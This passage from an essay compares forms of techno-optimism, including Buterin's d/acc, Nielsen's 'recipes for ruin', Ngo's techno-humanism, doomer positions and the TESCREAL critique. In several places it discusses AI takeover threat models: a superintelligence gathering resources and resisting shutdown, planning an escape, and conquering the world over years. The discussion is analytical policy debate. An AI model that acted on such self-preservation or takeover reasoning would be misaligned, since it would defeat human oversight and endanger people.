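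0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

If Karpf puts the chance of good policies at 20 percent, his figure is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Smith and Karpf agree on every conditional statement, but Smith expects the future to be good and Karpf doesn't. Karpf is right that a pessimist can accept the active version of techno-optimism. That version therefore doesn't fully describe Smith's outlook, because it leaves out his forecast that the future will be good.

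Karpf uses a policy decision as his own test. In October 2023, California ordered the robotaxi company Cruise to stop operating there after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and drove another 20 feet, and the company lied to regulators about it. Karpf expects that Andreessen would blame the regulators for slowing AI, and that Smith would want a penalty large enough to deter other companies. He is guessing about both men, and may be unfair to Andreessen, who had written in June 2023 that governments should enforce existing laws. If Karpf is right about Smith, the case distinguishes Smith from Andreessen but not from Karpf himself.

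Smith and Karpf would be more likely to disagree about a powerful new product that governments have not yet regulated. Smith points out that societies took a long time to learn to use printing presses and factories well, which suggests letting people use a technology and correcting the mistakes. Karpf shares the fear that generative AI will have terrible near-term effects because a handful of people will control it. Someone who gives good policies only a 20 percent chance has more reason to insist that they be in place before the product goes on sale. The two might also disagree about whether to break up a company like Google, since Smith values the research that monopoly profits pay for.

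Rules can slow engineers down less than they expect. One of Karpf's readers, who had worked in chemical manufacturing, recalled the safety standard that the American government introduced after disasters such as Bhopal in India. The reader and many colleagues thought it would make their work almost impossible, but came to believe it had made them better engineers. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Smith's view that consumer protections and labour laws helped technology benefit people.

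### Buterin's three diagrams

An active optimist still has to say which policies are the right ones. Six weeks after the manifesto appeared, Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed a general rule for choosing them. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a network that runs a cryptocurrency and other programs without a central operator.

He agrees with Andreessen about the past. On a chart of life expectancy over the last century, the world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic are visible as dips, but improvements in food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade would be incredibly costly, and that American drug regulators are much too cautious. But he also thinks that the direction of progress matters as well as the amount, and he explains this with three diagrams:

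- **The anti-technology view:** safety is behind us and dystopia is ahead.
- **The accelerationist view:** danger is behind us and utopia is ahead.
- **Buterin's view:** danger is behind us, and several paths lead forward, some good and some bad.

In the first two diagrams, people only have to decide whether to go forward. In the third, they also have to choose a path, because going faster down a bad one only gets them to a bad place sooner. Stopping isn't safe either, since the dangers behind them include hunger and disease.

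Buterin says companies trying to maximise profit will not automatically find the good paths. He accepts that later technology often repairs damage done by earlier technology, but says this happens only because people deliberately work towards it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and led governments and companies to fund the research.

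The economics of safety supports him. A school that buys air filters pays to protect its pupils, but the filters also protect the pupils' grandparents, who pay nothing. Companies will therefore sell fewer filters than would be best for everyone. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers kept almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit.

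Nielsen objects that Buterin doesn't explain how to change the market so that safety is profitable. Buterin (2025) later gave a partial answer in *d/acc* with deep funding, a method for dividing donations among projects. People are bad at judging the total value of a project. In one study he cites, they would pay about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding therefore asks jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Each juror answers only a few, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine who gets the money. This may divide donations more sensibly, but it doesn't explain who will provide them.

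### How d/acc sorts technologies

Buterin calls his proposal d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He judges a technology by whether it makes people easier to protect than to attack, and whether it works without giving more power to a central authority. He wants people to speed up technologies that do well on both counts and discourage those that mainly help attackers. The basic idea, differential technology development, came from effective altruism, but Buterin puts more emphasis on democracy and freedom.

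Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation support each other. Switzerland can leave a lot of power with its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people either live in constant danger or accept a powerful protector who may never give up power.

Buterin divides defence into four fields:

| Field | What people are defending against | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
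| Large physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet that keeps working in a war |
| Small physical, or biology | Natural and artificial pandemics | Air filters and quickly made vaccines |
| Computer security | Attackers whom everyone would recognise as attackers | Phones and browsers that are hard to hack |
| Information | Falsehoods and scams, where people may disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, which shows corrections that people across the political spectrum approve |

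For biology, he wants to make buildings and public health systems so resistant to airborne diseases that governments no longer need lockdowns or mandates. In his 2025 essay, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the virus in the air, most buildings have good filters, and 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay at home when their tester indicates they should.

Suppose, for example, that each infected person would normally infect three others, that filters and ventilation halve this to 1.5, and that the 60 percent who cooperate infect nobody. Each case then leads to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 new ones on average, and a thousand cases shrink to about six after ten rounds of infection. Without filters and ventilation, the average is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and a thousand cases grow to about 6,200. Filters can therefore help stop the disease even if they aren't enough alone, and they are almost useless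 to anyone who wants to start a pandemic.

For computer security, Buterin's favourite tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Website owners who want to keep out fake accounts could ask every user for a copy of their passport, but then the owners, and anyone who hacks the site, would know who all the users are. Electronic passports contain a digital signature from the government that issued them. A user's phone can prove that it has read a genuine signature without revealing whose passport it came from, and can produce a code that would be the same if that person tried to open a second account. The owners learn only that each user is a different real citizen.

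Buterin has spent his career on technologies of this kind, so he may overrate them. He admits to some "shoehorning" in classifying tools that help people reach agreement as defensive. But the case for air filters and vaccines doesn't depend on his interest in cryptocurrency.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though this doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin replies that freedom is also hard to define in borderline cases and is still worth having. This reply works well when most cases are clear, as with air filters. It works less well for AI systems that find flaws in software, because the same search helps a company repair its programs and a criminal break into them. The effect depends on who gets the system first and how quickly they can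 use what it finds.

### What Buterin proposes for AI

People who dismiss fears about AI often compare it with telephones, aeroplanes and the printing press, whose critics were mostly wrong. Buterin thinks AI belongs in a much smaller group of events, such as the origin of life or humans surpassing monkeys. He argues that almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI a reason to gather resources and protect itself, which could bring it into conflict with humans, who use resources and might try to switch it off. He also fears that a small elite could use AI to rule permanently, because robot soldiers wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and that even friendly machines might leave people living as their pets.

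He therefore distrusts proposals for a single international body to build superintelligent AI. In 2023 he ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by one group with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls are weak evidence about the wider public because, as Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money and would naturally dislike monopolies.

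Buterin also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Ethereum's supporters had to make a deliberate effort to stop one program from running most of their network, and its share fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. But an AI system that could improve itself might pull ahead before anyone could respond.

Buterin prefers building tools that extend people's abilities over building machines that act alone. For example, an artist and an AI system might take turns changing a picture. Devices that connect the brain directly to a computer could later make this cooperation much faster, and people might eventually merge with their machines.

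By 2025 Buterin had accepted that there might not be time to build better defences. The criticism of d/acc he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said defences would be a good plan if superintelligence were fifty years away, but it might be only six, so people also had to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin responded with two policies.

The first is legal liability. Buterin thinks the people who use an AI system should pay for the harm it does, because they decide what to do with it. Some users couldn't afford to pay, so he would also consider making the companies that develop or offer the system liable. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give a laboratory a reason to secure its machine for making DNA. Liability encourages people to take care, but Buterin admits that it doesn't restrain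 armies. It also can't fully deter a company from risking human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

If liability isn't enough, he would prepare a temporary worldwide pause. Governments would require every new industrial AI chip to include a component that stops it from running unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, approve every week. The approvals would apply to every chip or to none, so no country could exempt its own. At a critical moment, the three bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

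Buterin writes fondly of accelerationism, but he also proposes a worldwide off switch for industrial AI. Edith, the pharmacist who wants governments to hold back dangerous systems, is not a techno-optimist by Andreessen's definition but could easily be one by Buterin's.

The proposal is in tension with his dislike of central power. If all three bodies must approve, any one of them can stop the world's AI industry. Buterin can reply that they could only stop everyone at once, which is much less useful to a tyrant than being able to stop only rivals. The switch also works only on chips that contain it, so governments would have to agree years before the emergency, and companies would go on using older chips in the meantime. Buterin calls both policies stopgaps. He expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the purpose of a pause is to gain time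 for better defences.

Buterin returned to the subject in November 2026, when AI had advanced in two years from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he criticises "Plan C", a strategy the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, AI companies that care about safety race to get ahead of those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

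Buterin thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. He thinks Plan C fails this test because its supporters assume they are the good side. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also argues that several companies could adopt the same plan, see one another as dangerous, and start an arms race. In 2025, he had made a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner's plan for an American race.

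A supporter of Plan C can answer that somebody will build superintelligent AI anyway, and that it would be better if a careful company got there first. That is a good argument if outsiders can tell which company is careful and that company would stop to work on safety. If outsiders can't tell, the plan gives every company an excuse to hurry.

According to EconoTimes, Buterin's alternative combines public access to AI models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. An earlier EconoTimes article, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), reports that he also argues for wider access to open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it.

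Open weights would spread power more widely, but they fit badly with the pause Buterin proposed in 2025. A company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. The pause could stop people from running the largest models in data centres, but smaller ones would keep working on consumer machines, which it exempts. Attackers would also get the same model as defenders. His best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that closed models leave everyone else dependent on the few companies that own them.

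### Whether defence can keep up

Nielsen calls Buterin's essay "a terrific vision", but he wouldn't embrace d/acc without changes. People have usually dealt with dangerous technologies by noticing the harm and responding to it, and worse threats have led to stronger responses. They gave up asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, even though companies were making money from them. Nielsen thinks d/acc would strengthen this process, but he worries about technologies that leave no time to respond.

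*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) calls these technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But physicists learned to destroy a city with two pieces of metal that a person could safely carry, which would have seemed impossible a few decades earlier. Researchers have also accidentally made the mousepox virus much deadlier, and later versions could kill even vaccinated mice.

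Whether a recipe leads to ruin depends partly on which defences already exist. A germ that would devastate one population might not harm an immune one, and long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country that built a working shield first. Buterin's plan to speed up defence is right for these cases. But Nielsen thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. His most plausible example is a tiny machine that is easy to build and copies itself without limit. He writes that something similar has happened at least twice on Earth, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen.

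Numbers show how good a defence would have to be. Suppose that a recipe becomes public and that one person in 100 million wants to use it, which is 80 people in a world of 8 billion. If defences stop each attempt with a probability of 99 percent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Defences that stop 99.9 percent of attempts lower the chance of catastrophe to about 8 percent. Better defence prevents most of the risk in this example, but 8 percent is still a terrible chance. Defenders have to succeed every time, and Nielsen's dominant recipes are the ones for which defences cannot stop even 99 percent of attempts.

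Buterin has said that an attacker's advantage in one field does not by itself mean failure. This is true when the damage is limited, since people can absorb some losses there and be strong in other fields. That strength doesn't help if a single successful attack would end civilisation. Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection against a dominant recipe is never to learn it, which means holding back some branches of science.

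That would be much harder than banning asbestos. Somebody would have to decide which research to stop before knowing exactly what it would reveal, and enforce the decision in every country. These are the powers Buterin least wants to give a central authority. Choosing between the risk of ruin and the risk of tyranny is the hardest problem for his version of techno-optimism. He has not solved it, though with his pause he tries to get the benefits of central control while using as little of it as possible.

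Superintelligent AI makes the problem more urgent because it could speed up the discovery of such recipes. Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention to whether AI systems will obey their owners. A perfectly obedient system could still help a doomsday cult, so he thinks the power a system gives to whoever directs it, or to itself, matters more. He makes the same objection to brain-computer interfaces, which Buterin's hopes for superintelligence partly depend on. They might help people resist a rogue AI system, but they could also give dangerous people new ways to do harm.

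Nielsen believes that someone will probably discover a recipe for ruin if science continues under present institutions, but he calls this an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail. He says detailed arguments are hard to give because finding a method that people can already describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and because a convincing description might help someone carry it out. Both points are reasonable, but they make his claim hard to test, which is the complaint Andreessen made about fears of AI in June 2023. Nielsen suspects that many economists are unconvinced because they have less sense than physicists or chemists of what is physically possible, and that physicists have poor intuitions about economics. If so, people like Smith may disagree with people like Nielsen about AI mostly because of their training.

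### Ngo's replacement for the word

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, also answered the manifesto in 2023, but he concluded that he was not a techno-optimist. He thinks the manifesto's philosophy was right for nearly all of history. He is as angry as Andreessen about delays, including the 23 years a malaria vaccine spent in clinical trials. The World Health Organization's precautions accounted for six of those years, even though other regulators had already approved the vaccine.

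Ngo thinks technology's growing power has since made simple optimism outdated, for three reasons. Wars can now be far more destructive, and he thinks luck and a few brave individuals helped prevent a nuclear one. Technology also lets people exploit others on a larger scale, as in the slave trade, totalitarian states and today's factory farms. Finally, reckless or malicious people can do more damage, for example by releasing an engineered virus.

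Ngo gave up the label because of AI, and these problems alone would not have changed his mind. Wars have become rarer as the world has grown richer, and technology may end factory farming by making cheap meat without animals. He admits that a solution that undermined progress would probably do more harm than the problems themselves.

He expects people to use AI systems as tools at first, which will increase both the benefits and the three problems, though nobody knows which will grow more. Later, he expects AI systems to act as agents with values of their own. This threatens the main reason for techno-optimism, which is that people who are free to make decisions usually push the world towards what people value. If AI systems make many of the decisions, they will push the world towards what they value instead, and researchers don't understand well enough how those values develop.

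Ngo still thinks the most likely result is good, with AI systems that help people become wiser. He would therefore qualify as an optimist under much of Danaher's account, including its modest form, in which success is possible and depends on what people do. He may not qualify under Königs's account, since a small chance of permanently losing control could outweigh the benefits. Ngo rejects the label because he thinks people can no longer assume that freedom and faster innovation will produce the good result.

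Ngo calls his alternative techno-humanism, a term he borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It combines enthusiasm for technology with a research programme. People understand machines much better than they understand minds, communities or their own values, and Ngo wants them to use science to close that gap. Researchers would study what motivates AI systems, test new voting methods and prediction markets, and work out how to check knowledge that AI systems produce. With this understanding, governments could slow technological development more precisely than they do today.

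Techno-humanists and techno-optimists want most of the same inventions, and Ngo thinks they disagree mainly about the order in which to make them. Techno-optimists worry about the patients who will die if AI arrives late, while techno-humanists think that humanity has plenty of time on a cosmic scale and could not start again if it lost control. But Ngo warns against relying too much on calculations about humanity's entire future, because people have often used such arguments to justify tyranny.

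Ngo's proposal has some of the same problems as Buterin's. It depends on research on minds and institutions advancing faster than AI, and Ngo gives reasons to hope for this but doesn't estimate how long it would take. Both proposals help only if the defences or the understanding come first, so supporters of either have a reason to consider slowing AI when it is moving too quickly.

One of Ngo's readers objected that techno-optimists were already humanists. Jason Crawford, a writer who promotes the study of progress, regularly shares projects such as making sculpture cheaper and preventing tooth decay, and even Andreessen cites writers with hopeful visions of humanity. The reader thought it would be better to encourage the humanist side of techno-optimism than to start a separate movement. Smith is good evidence for this view, since he calls himself a humanist and uses the heading "Techno-optimism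 is humanism".

The reader is right that Ngo isn't the only one with humane values. But Smith's humanism consists largely of trusting societies with more choices, and Ngo's argument is about whether humans will still make those choices. Someone can share all of Smith's values and accept that argument, so the disagreement is about AI, which the new name doesn't make clear. The name is also ambiguous, since Harari used it for the project of upgrading humans so that they stay relevant in a world dominated by AI. Ngo doesn't expect such upgrades to help or harm anyone soon, and thinks it is more urgent for people to understand their own values.

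## People who fear AI and call themselves techno-optimists

Ngo gave up the name "techno-optimist" because of AI, but some people who fear AI far more than he does have kept it. Liron Shapira, who runs a newsletter of debates about AI risk, calls himself a doomer and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent. When an interviewer suggested in 2026 that he had the background of a "techno-optimist libertarian", Shapira answered, "Totally." They were discussing the US government's ban on Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Shapira thought the government had handled it like a "clown show", but he welcomed the ban because it amounted to a pause. In another 2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(doom)*, he also describes a "techno-optimist forecast" for the years before superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. He calls it the Icarus curve, after the boy in the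 Greek myth who flew well until he got too close to the sun.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no and say they champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on almost any "mad invention". They even approve of the coal London burned as it industrialised, although the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer, because the world was better off afterwards.

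So Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence because it gambles with the whole species, not merely because it endangers people who never agreed to the risk. If a company loses that gamble, there will be no survivors to benefit later. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they say they are less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios, and that the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They call themselves realists rather than optimists or pessimists. Elsewhere on the site, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* addresses "our fellow technophiles", meaning people who favour progress, whether or not they enjoy gadgets.

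Many people who want to stop AI now also want to build it later. One writer on an effective altruism forum expects humanity to destroy itself with AI, yet thinks it critically important to build superintelligence eventually, because it could put the resources of the universe to wonderful use. This writer counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks, as "safe" if using it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. The writer's point is that current methods don't come close to meeting even this low standard, though a system too weak to do anything important would meet it easily. The writer also complains that people who talk about "safety" tend to endorse the precautionary principle and other "nonsense". Andreessen included the same principle in his list of enemies.

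The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Doomers* traces the fear of AI back to the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1980s, and to their "extreme techno-optimism". Outsiders now hear less about the hopes of people who fear AI. According to *Positive visions for AI*, the people most afraid of extinction concentrate on preventing it, and those who work on policy avoid talking about a science-fiction future because they don't want to look weird.

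### The technology bucket error

The usual answer to these people is that earlier inventions turned out well. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues that history is a helpful guide even in times that feel unprecedented, and that it shows technology making lives better. Yglesias had already objected that a good record overall doesn't make every technology good. Some opponents of advanced AI go further, arguing that "technology" isn't a useful category for forecasting and that using it this way is a bucket error.

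Anna Salamon, who coined the term, gave the example of a little girl who wants to be a writer. When an adult points out that she has misspelled a word, she bursts into tears and insists that she can be a writer. She has put "can spell" and "can be a writer" in one mental bucket, so bad news about one seems like bad news about the other.

On this view, people make the same mistake with technology. A plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a monitor that keeps diabetics alive are all technology. Technologies apply knowledge and usually increase somebody's abilities, but we can't tell from that whether a new one will help or hurt. People who praise technology's record also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, because they think of those as weapons rather than technology. Governments have restricted both, and it is hard to argue that this held the world back.

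Someone could reasonably call AI a tool, a weapon and, once it is general enough, an alien mind, all at once. The history of tools is encouraging, the history of weapons is less so, and the way humans have treated less intelligent animals is a bad precedent for meeting a mind more intelligent than ours. People could ask directly how such a system might harm them and whether they could stop it, instead of choosing one category. Yudkowsky and Soares point to abilities that no earlier machine had, such as planning an escape or building technology more powerful than itself.

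The argument also counts against people who dislike technology. If it is right, "technology" is too broad a category to show whether AI will be good or bad.

### Whether AI is an exception

A defender of the old rule that "technological progress is good" can reply that it was only ever a rule of thumb. Most people think lying is wrong, but not always wrong, and they use the rule against it as a reminder to demand a strong reason before they lie. They can likewise presume that a new technology is good unless they have a strong reason to think otherwise. This presumption is especially useful if people are biased against new inventions, as they seem to be when they complain about new technology while using technology that is only slightly older. This is a good defence, but a rule of thumb allows exceptions, so people still have to judge from the evidence whether AI is one.

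Another reply is that forecasters should use the broadest category because it contains the most examples. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows which narrower category it belongs in, and a person who picks "weapons" may be picking the answer she wants. But a large number of examples is little help if they are too different from the case being forecast. An insurer who has never covered a fireworks factory would start from the average premium for all buildings and raise it sharply because of the gunpowder.

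Some supporters of AI say that humanity should take the risk anyway, like a patient who accepts a bone-marrow transplant. The operation may kill two patients in three, but without it they would all die. The comparison works for a dying person who cares only about her own survival. But humanity as a whole isn't dying, and it could build AI later, when people know how to do it more safely.

The most common objection is that everyone who raised an alarm about a past technology also called it an exception. Jason Crawford's *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023) gives an example from the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive service existed. A British commentator thought people would sooner strap themselves to a rocket than travel at eighteen miles an hour, and hoped Parliament would limit speeds to eight or nine. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Noah Smith asks what would have happened if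 people had been too afraid of agriculture to stop hunting and gathering. Yudkowsky has also made bad forecasts. In 1996 he predicted that computers would overtake humanity in 2021, and he later expected his own team to build superintelligence by about 2010. These failures are a good reason to distrust his dates, but less of a reason to distrust his predictions about what superintelligence would do.

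Some invented numbers show the objection's strength and its limits. Suppose, as before, that one serious alarm in fifty is correct. Suppose also that 95 percent of people who raise true alarms say "this time is different", and that 80 percent of those who raise false alarms say it too. Hearing the phrase then raises the probability that an alarm is true from 2 percent to only about 2.4 percent. A feature ten times as common in true alarms as in false ones would raise it to about 17 percent. Insisting that AI is different therefore adds almost nothing to the case for fearing it, but showing how it differs could add a lot. For example, an AI might resist attempts to switch it off, which was never a concern with locomotives.

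The people who build a dangerous technology can also be wrong about it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. People survived the error and could correct the calculation.

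The objection that people should judge a movement by what it opposes is harder to answer. A campaigner gives up nothing by praising geothermal energy. If she succeeds in stopping AI, patients it would have cured will die, whatever her views on other technologies. Her allies may also include people who dislike technology in general, and they could keep a ban in place long after her reasons for it stopped applying.

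This is right about consequences, since the effects of a law don't depend on its supporters' other opinions. But it is a poor way to decide who is against technology. Someone who campaigned all her life against leaded petrol and nothing else was not against cars. A campaigner's other opinions also help predict when she would stop campaigning, which matters a great deal if the proposed ban is temporary.

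Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, starts from a very similar position but reaches the opposite conclusion about AI in his 2026 essay *2023*. He thinks technology has been "overwhelmingly good" and regards techno-optimism as a duty to his ancestors and descendants. He opposes bans and pauses, but says he would support a ban if he believed, as Yudkowsky does, that a superintelligence might go almost overnight from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to building tiny machines that could take over the world.

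Ball doesn't believe this, because he thinks a lack of intelligence is often not what holds people back. If Aristotle had raised a child with an IQ of 1,000, the child would not have invented all of modern science, because much of science comes from experiments, which take time. Any intelligence, however great, would have to wait to find out exactly where the rivers will run on a dry planet 50 years after the rain begins. Other knowledge is hidden inside organisations such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, where no single employee knows everything the company can do. Ball thinks that conquering the world would require too much of this kind of knowledge.

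This is a strong argument against a takeover in one night, but a weaker one against a takeover that lasts ten years, during which an AI system could run its experiments with money and laboratories that companies had willingly given it. Ball also promotes automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would loosen the limit he relies on. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what a superintelligence could do, but they hardly disagree about whether technology has been good.

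### What "optimist" and "pessimist" leave out

Some writers on AI risk forums want to abandon the terms "AI optimist" and "AI pessimist", which they say conflate how likely an outcome is with how good it would be. A person can be optimistic because she thinks a good outcome is likely, because she thinks a possible outcome would be very good, or because she has a plan and intends to carry it out. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 60 percent may therefore go to work full of energy, while someone who puts it below 1 percent may feel pessimistic because she can't see how to reduce it.

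The word "optimist" can therefore describe both someone who expects a treaty to prevent superintelligence and someone who looks forward to AI replacing humanity, since the first is optimistic about the treaty and the second about AI. Some writers use the term only for expectations about how powerful the technology will be. Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, counts himself a technology optimist because he expects that people can build AGI. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) treats doomers as an outgrowth of techno-optimism because both groups expect enormous changes soon. In this sense, Shapira and Andreessen are both optimists, and people who think AI is overrated are pessimists.

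The label is also confusing because it suggests a cheerful temperament. That makes "optimist" sound like a compliment, and people may feel some pressure to believe that the risk is low in order to deserve it. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who think extinction from AI is unlikely, adopted "AI optimism" as a brand. Critics thought this would turn a forecast into a group identity, making it harder for members to change their minds. One of these critics still considered the communities worried about AI pessimistic, and saw the brand as a reaction to them.

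Those communities are less uniform than this description suggests. The AI researcher Rohin Shah said in 2019 that there was a 90 percent chance of AI being safe without extra effort. In 2022 another researcher, Paul Christiano, put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and in 2023 Scott Alexander put it at about 33 percent. All three took the danger seriously but thought humanity would probably survive.

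The labels also describe policies poorly. When the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio argued in public about extinction, the press called LeCun the optimist and Bengio the pessimist. LeCun wanted companies to publish their AI systems for anyone to use. Bengio compared this to letting everyone own a machine gun, and complained that the world was spending 50 to 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. A reader who knew only the labels could not have guessed these positions. One forum user found the whole discussion overcomplicated, saying that optimists simply think AI will go well and pessimists think it will go badly. Those definitions work for forecasts, but they don't tell a reader which policies the forecaster supports.

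Two people with the same forecast can even end up with opposite labels. Suppose the pharmacist Edith and her brother Martin both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if companies build advanced AI now. Both would accept a ten-year delay if it cut the risk by at least five percentage points.

| | Risk now | Risk after a ten-year delay | Reduction | Preferred policy | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
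| Edith | 10% | 2% | 8 points | Delay | Doomer |
| Martin | 10% | 9% | 1 point | Build now | Optimist |

Edith and Martin agree about the danger and about how much safety is worth. They disagree only about what researchers could achieve in ten years, which neither label describes. They could also have differed over how bad extinction would be, as in the earlier expected-value example. In real debates, Christiano called a risk of 10 to 20 percent "high enough to obsess over", while others say that the general rule that technology is good still applies to AI at a 10 percent risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain of disaster, but they think that even someone who puts the odds at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

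### Crawford's solutionism

Crawford wants to replace the quarrel between optimists and pessimists with "solutionism." The critic Evgeny Morozov had used the word as an insult for people who expect technical fixes to cure social problems, but Crawford uses it to praise people who admit that problems are real and try to solve them. He wrote for readers who love progress and get angry at predictions of doom.

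Crawford argues that safety is one of the things progress has achieved. Early cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and X-ray technicians worked without shielding until some had to have their hands amputated. Engineers and doctors learned to prevent such injuries after people had suffered them. Over the 20th century, it became more common to test products before selling them. Crawford thinks this was an improvement, but he also thinks that concern for safety has become an obsession, has stunted nuclear power, and is a "favorite weapon" of anyone who opposes a new technology.

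He also argues that people are already worried about AI, and that governments will adopt somebody else's plan if AI's supporters offer no way to develop it safely. He fears an agency that approves nothing, as happened with nuclear power, and prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, in which companies have introduced the technology cautiously and in stages.

Crawford says technologists should look for risks to make technology safer, not to slow or stop it. But sometimes the only way to make a technology safer is to slow it. Clinical trials, one of his own examples of progress in safety, delay every new drug by years. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control a superintelligence and companies can build one in three, a solutionist has to ask the companies to wait. Crawford's plea is compatible with this, since it rules out delay as a goal but not as a method. It offers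 less to someone who thinks a superintelligence can't be controlled.

### The TESCREAL charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, think it is no surprise that people who fear AI sound like techno-optimists. They argue that the doomers and the accelerationists share one utopian ideology, or a bundle of overlapping ones. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, effective altruism and five other movements:

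- **Extropianism** and **cosmism**, two similar hopes of settling space and creating or becoming posthuman minds.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that people will fairly soon create a superhuman intelligence.
- **Rationalism**, here the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people think and decide better.
- **Longtermism**, the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

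In June 2023, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traced AI's boosters and doomers to these common origins. For a while, Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises a 2024 paper in which she and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for the harm they do. In the paper's abstract, on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, they add that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test one as undefined as AGI.

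Torres has called the futures that accelerationists and effective altruists imagine "more or less identical", and this is the part of the charge that matters most here. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres describes the shared belief that superintelligence will either make people immortal in a world of abundance or escape control and destroy them. Doomers and accelerationists disagree about which will happen by default (Salon, 2024).

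Yudkowsky and Soares are the best evidence that people who fear AI can also be techno-optimists. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of their book, Torres quotes a 2024 MIRI report that says it would be "tragic" never to build smarter-than-human systems. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, though Yudkowsky added that people don't face this choice. Torres concludes that the two men would count humanity as having survived if posthumans replaced it, and that superintelligence would therefore end the human species whether or not it was controlled.

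Torres accuses them of concealing this from readers. This is only partly fair, because the book's website says that humanity could one day put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely, and describes the authors' love for the "strange and alien minds" that people might create. But someone who joins their campaign to keep humans in charge of the earth has good reason to ask what the authors hope will come afterwards.

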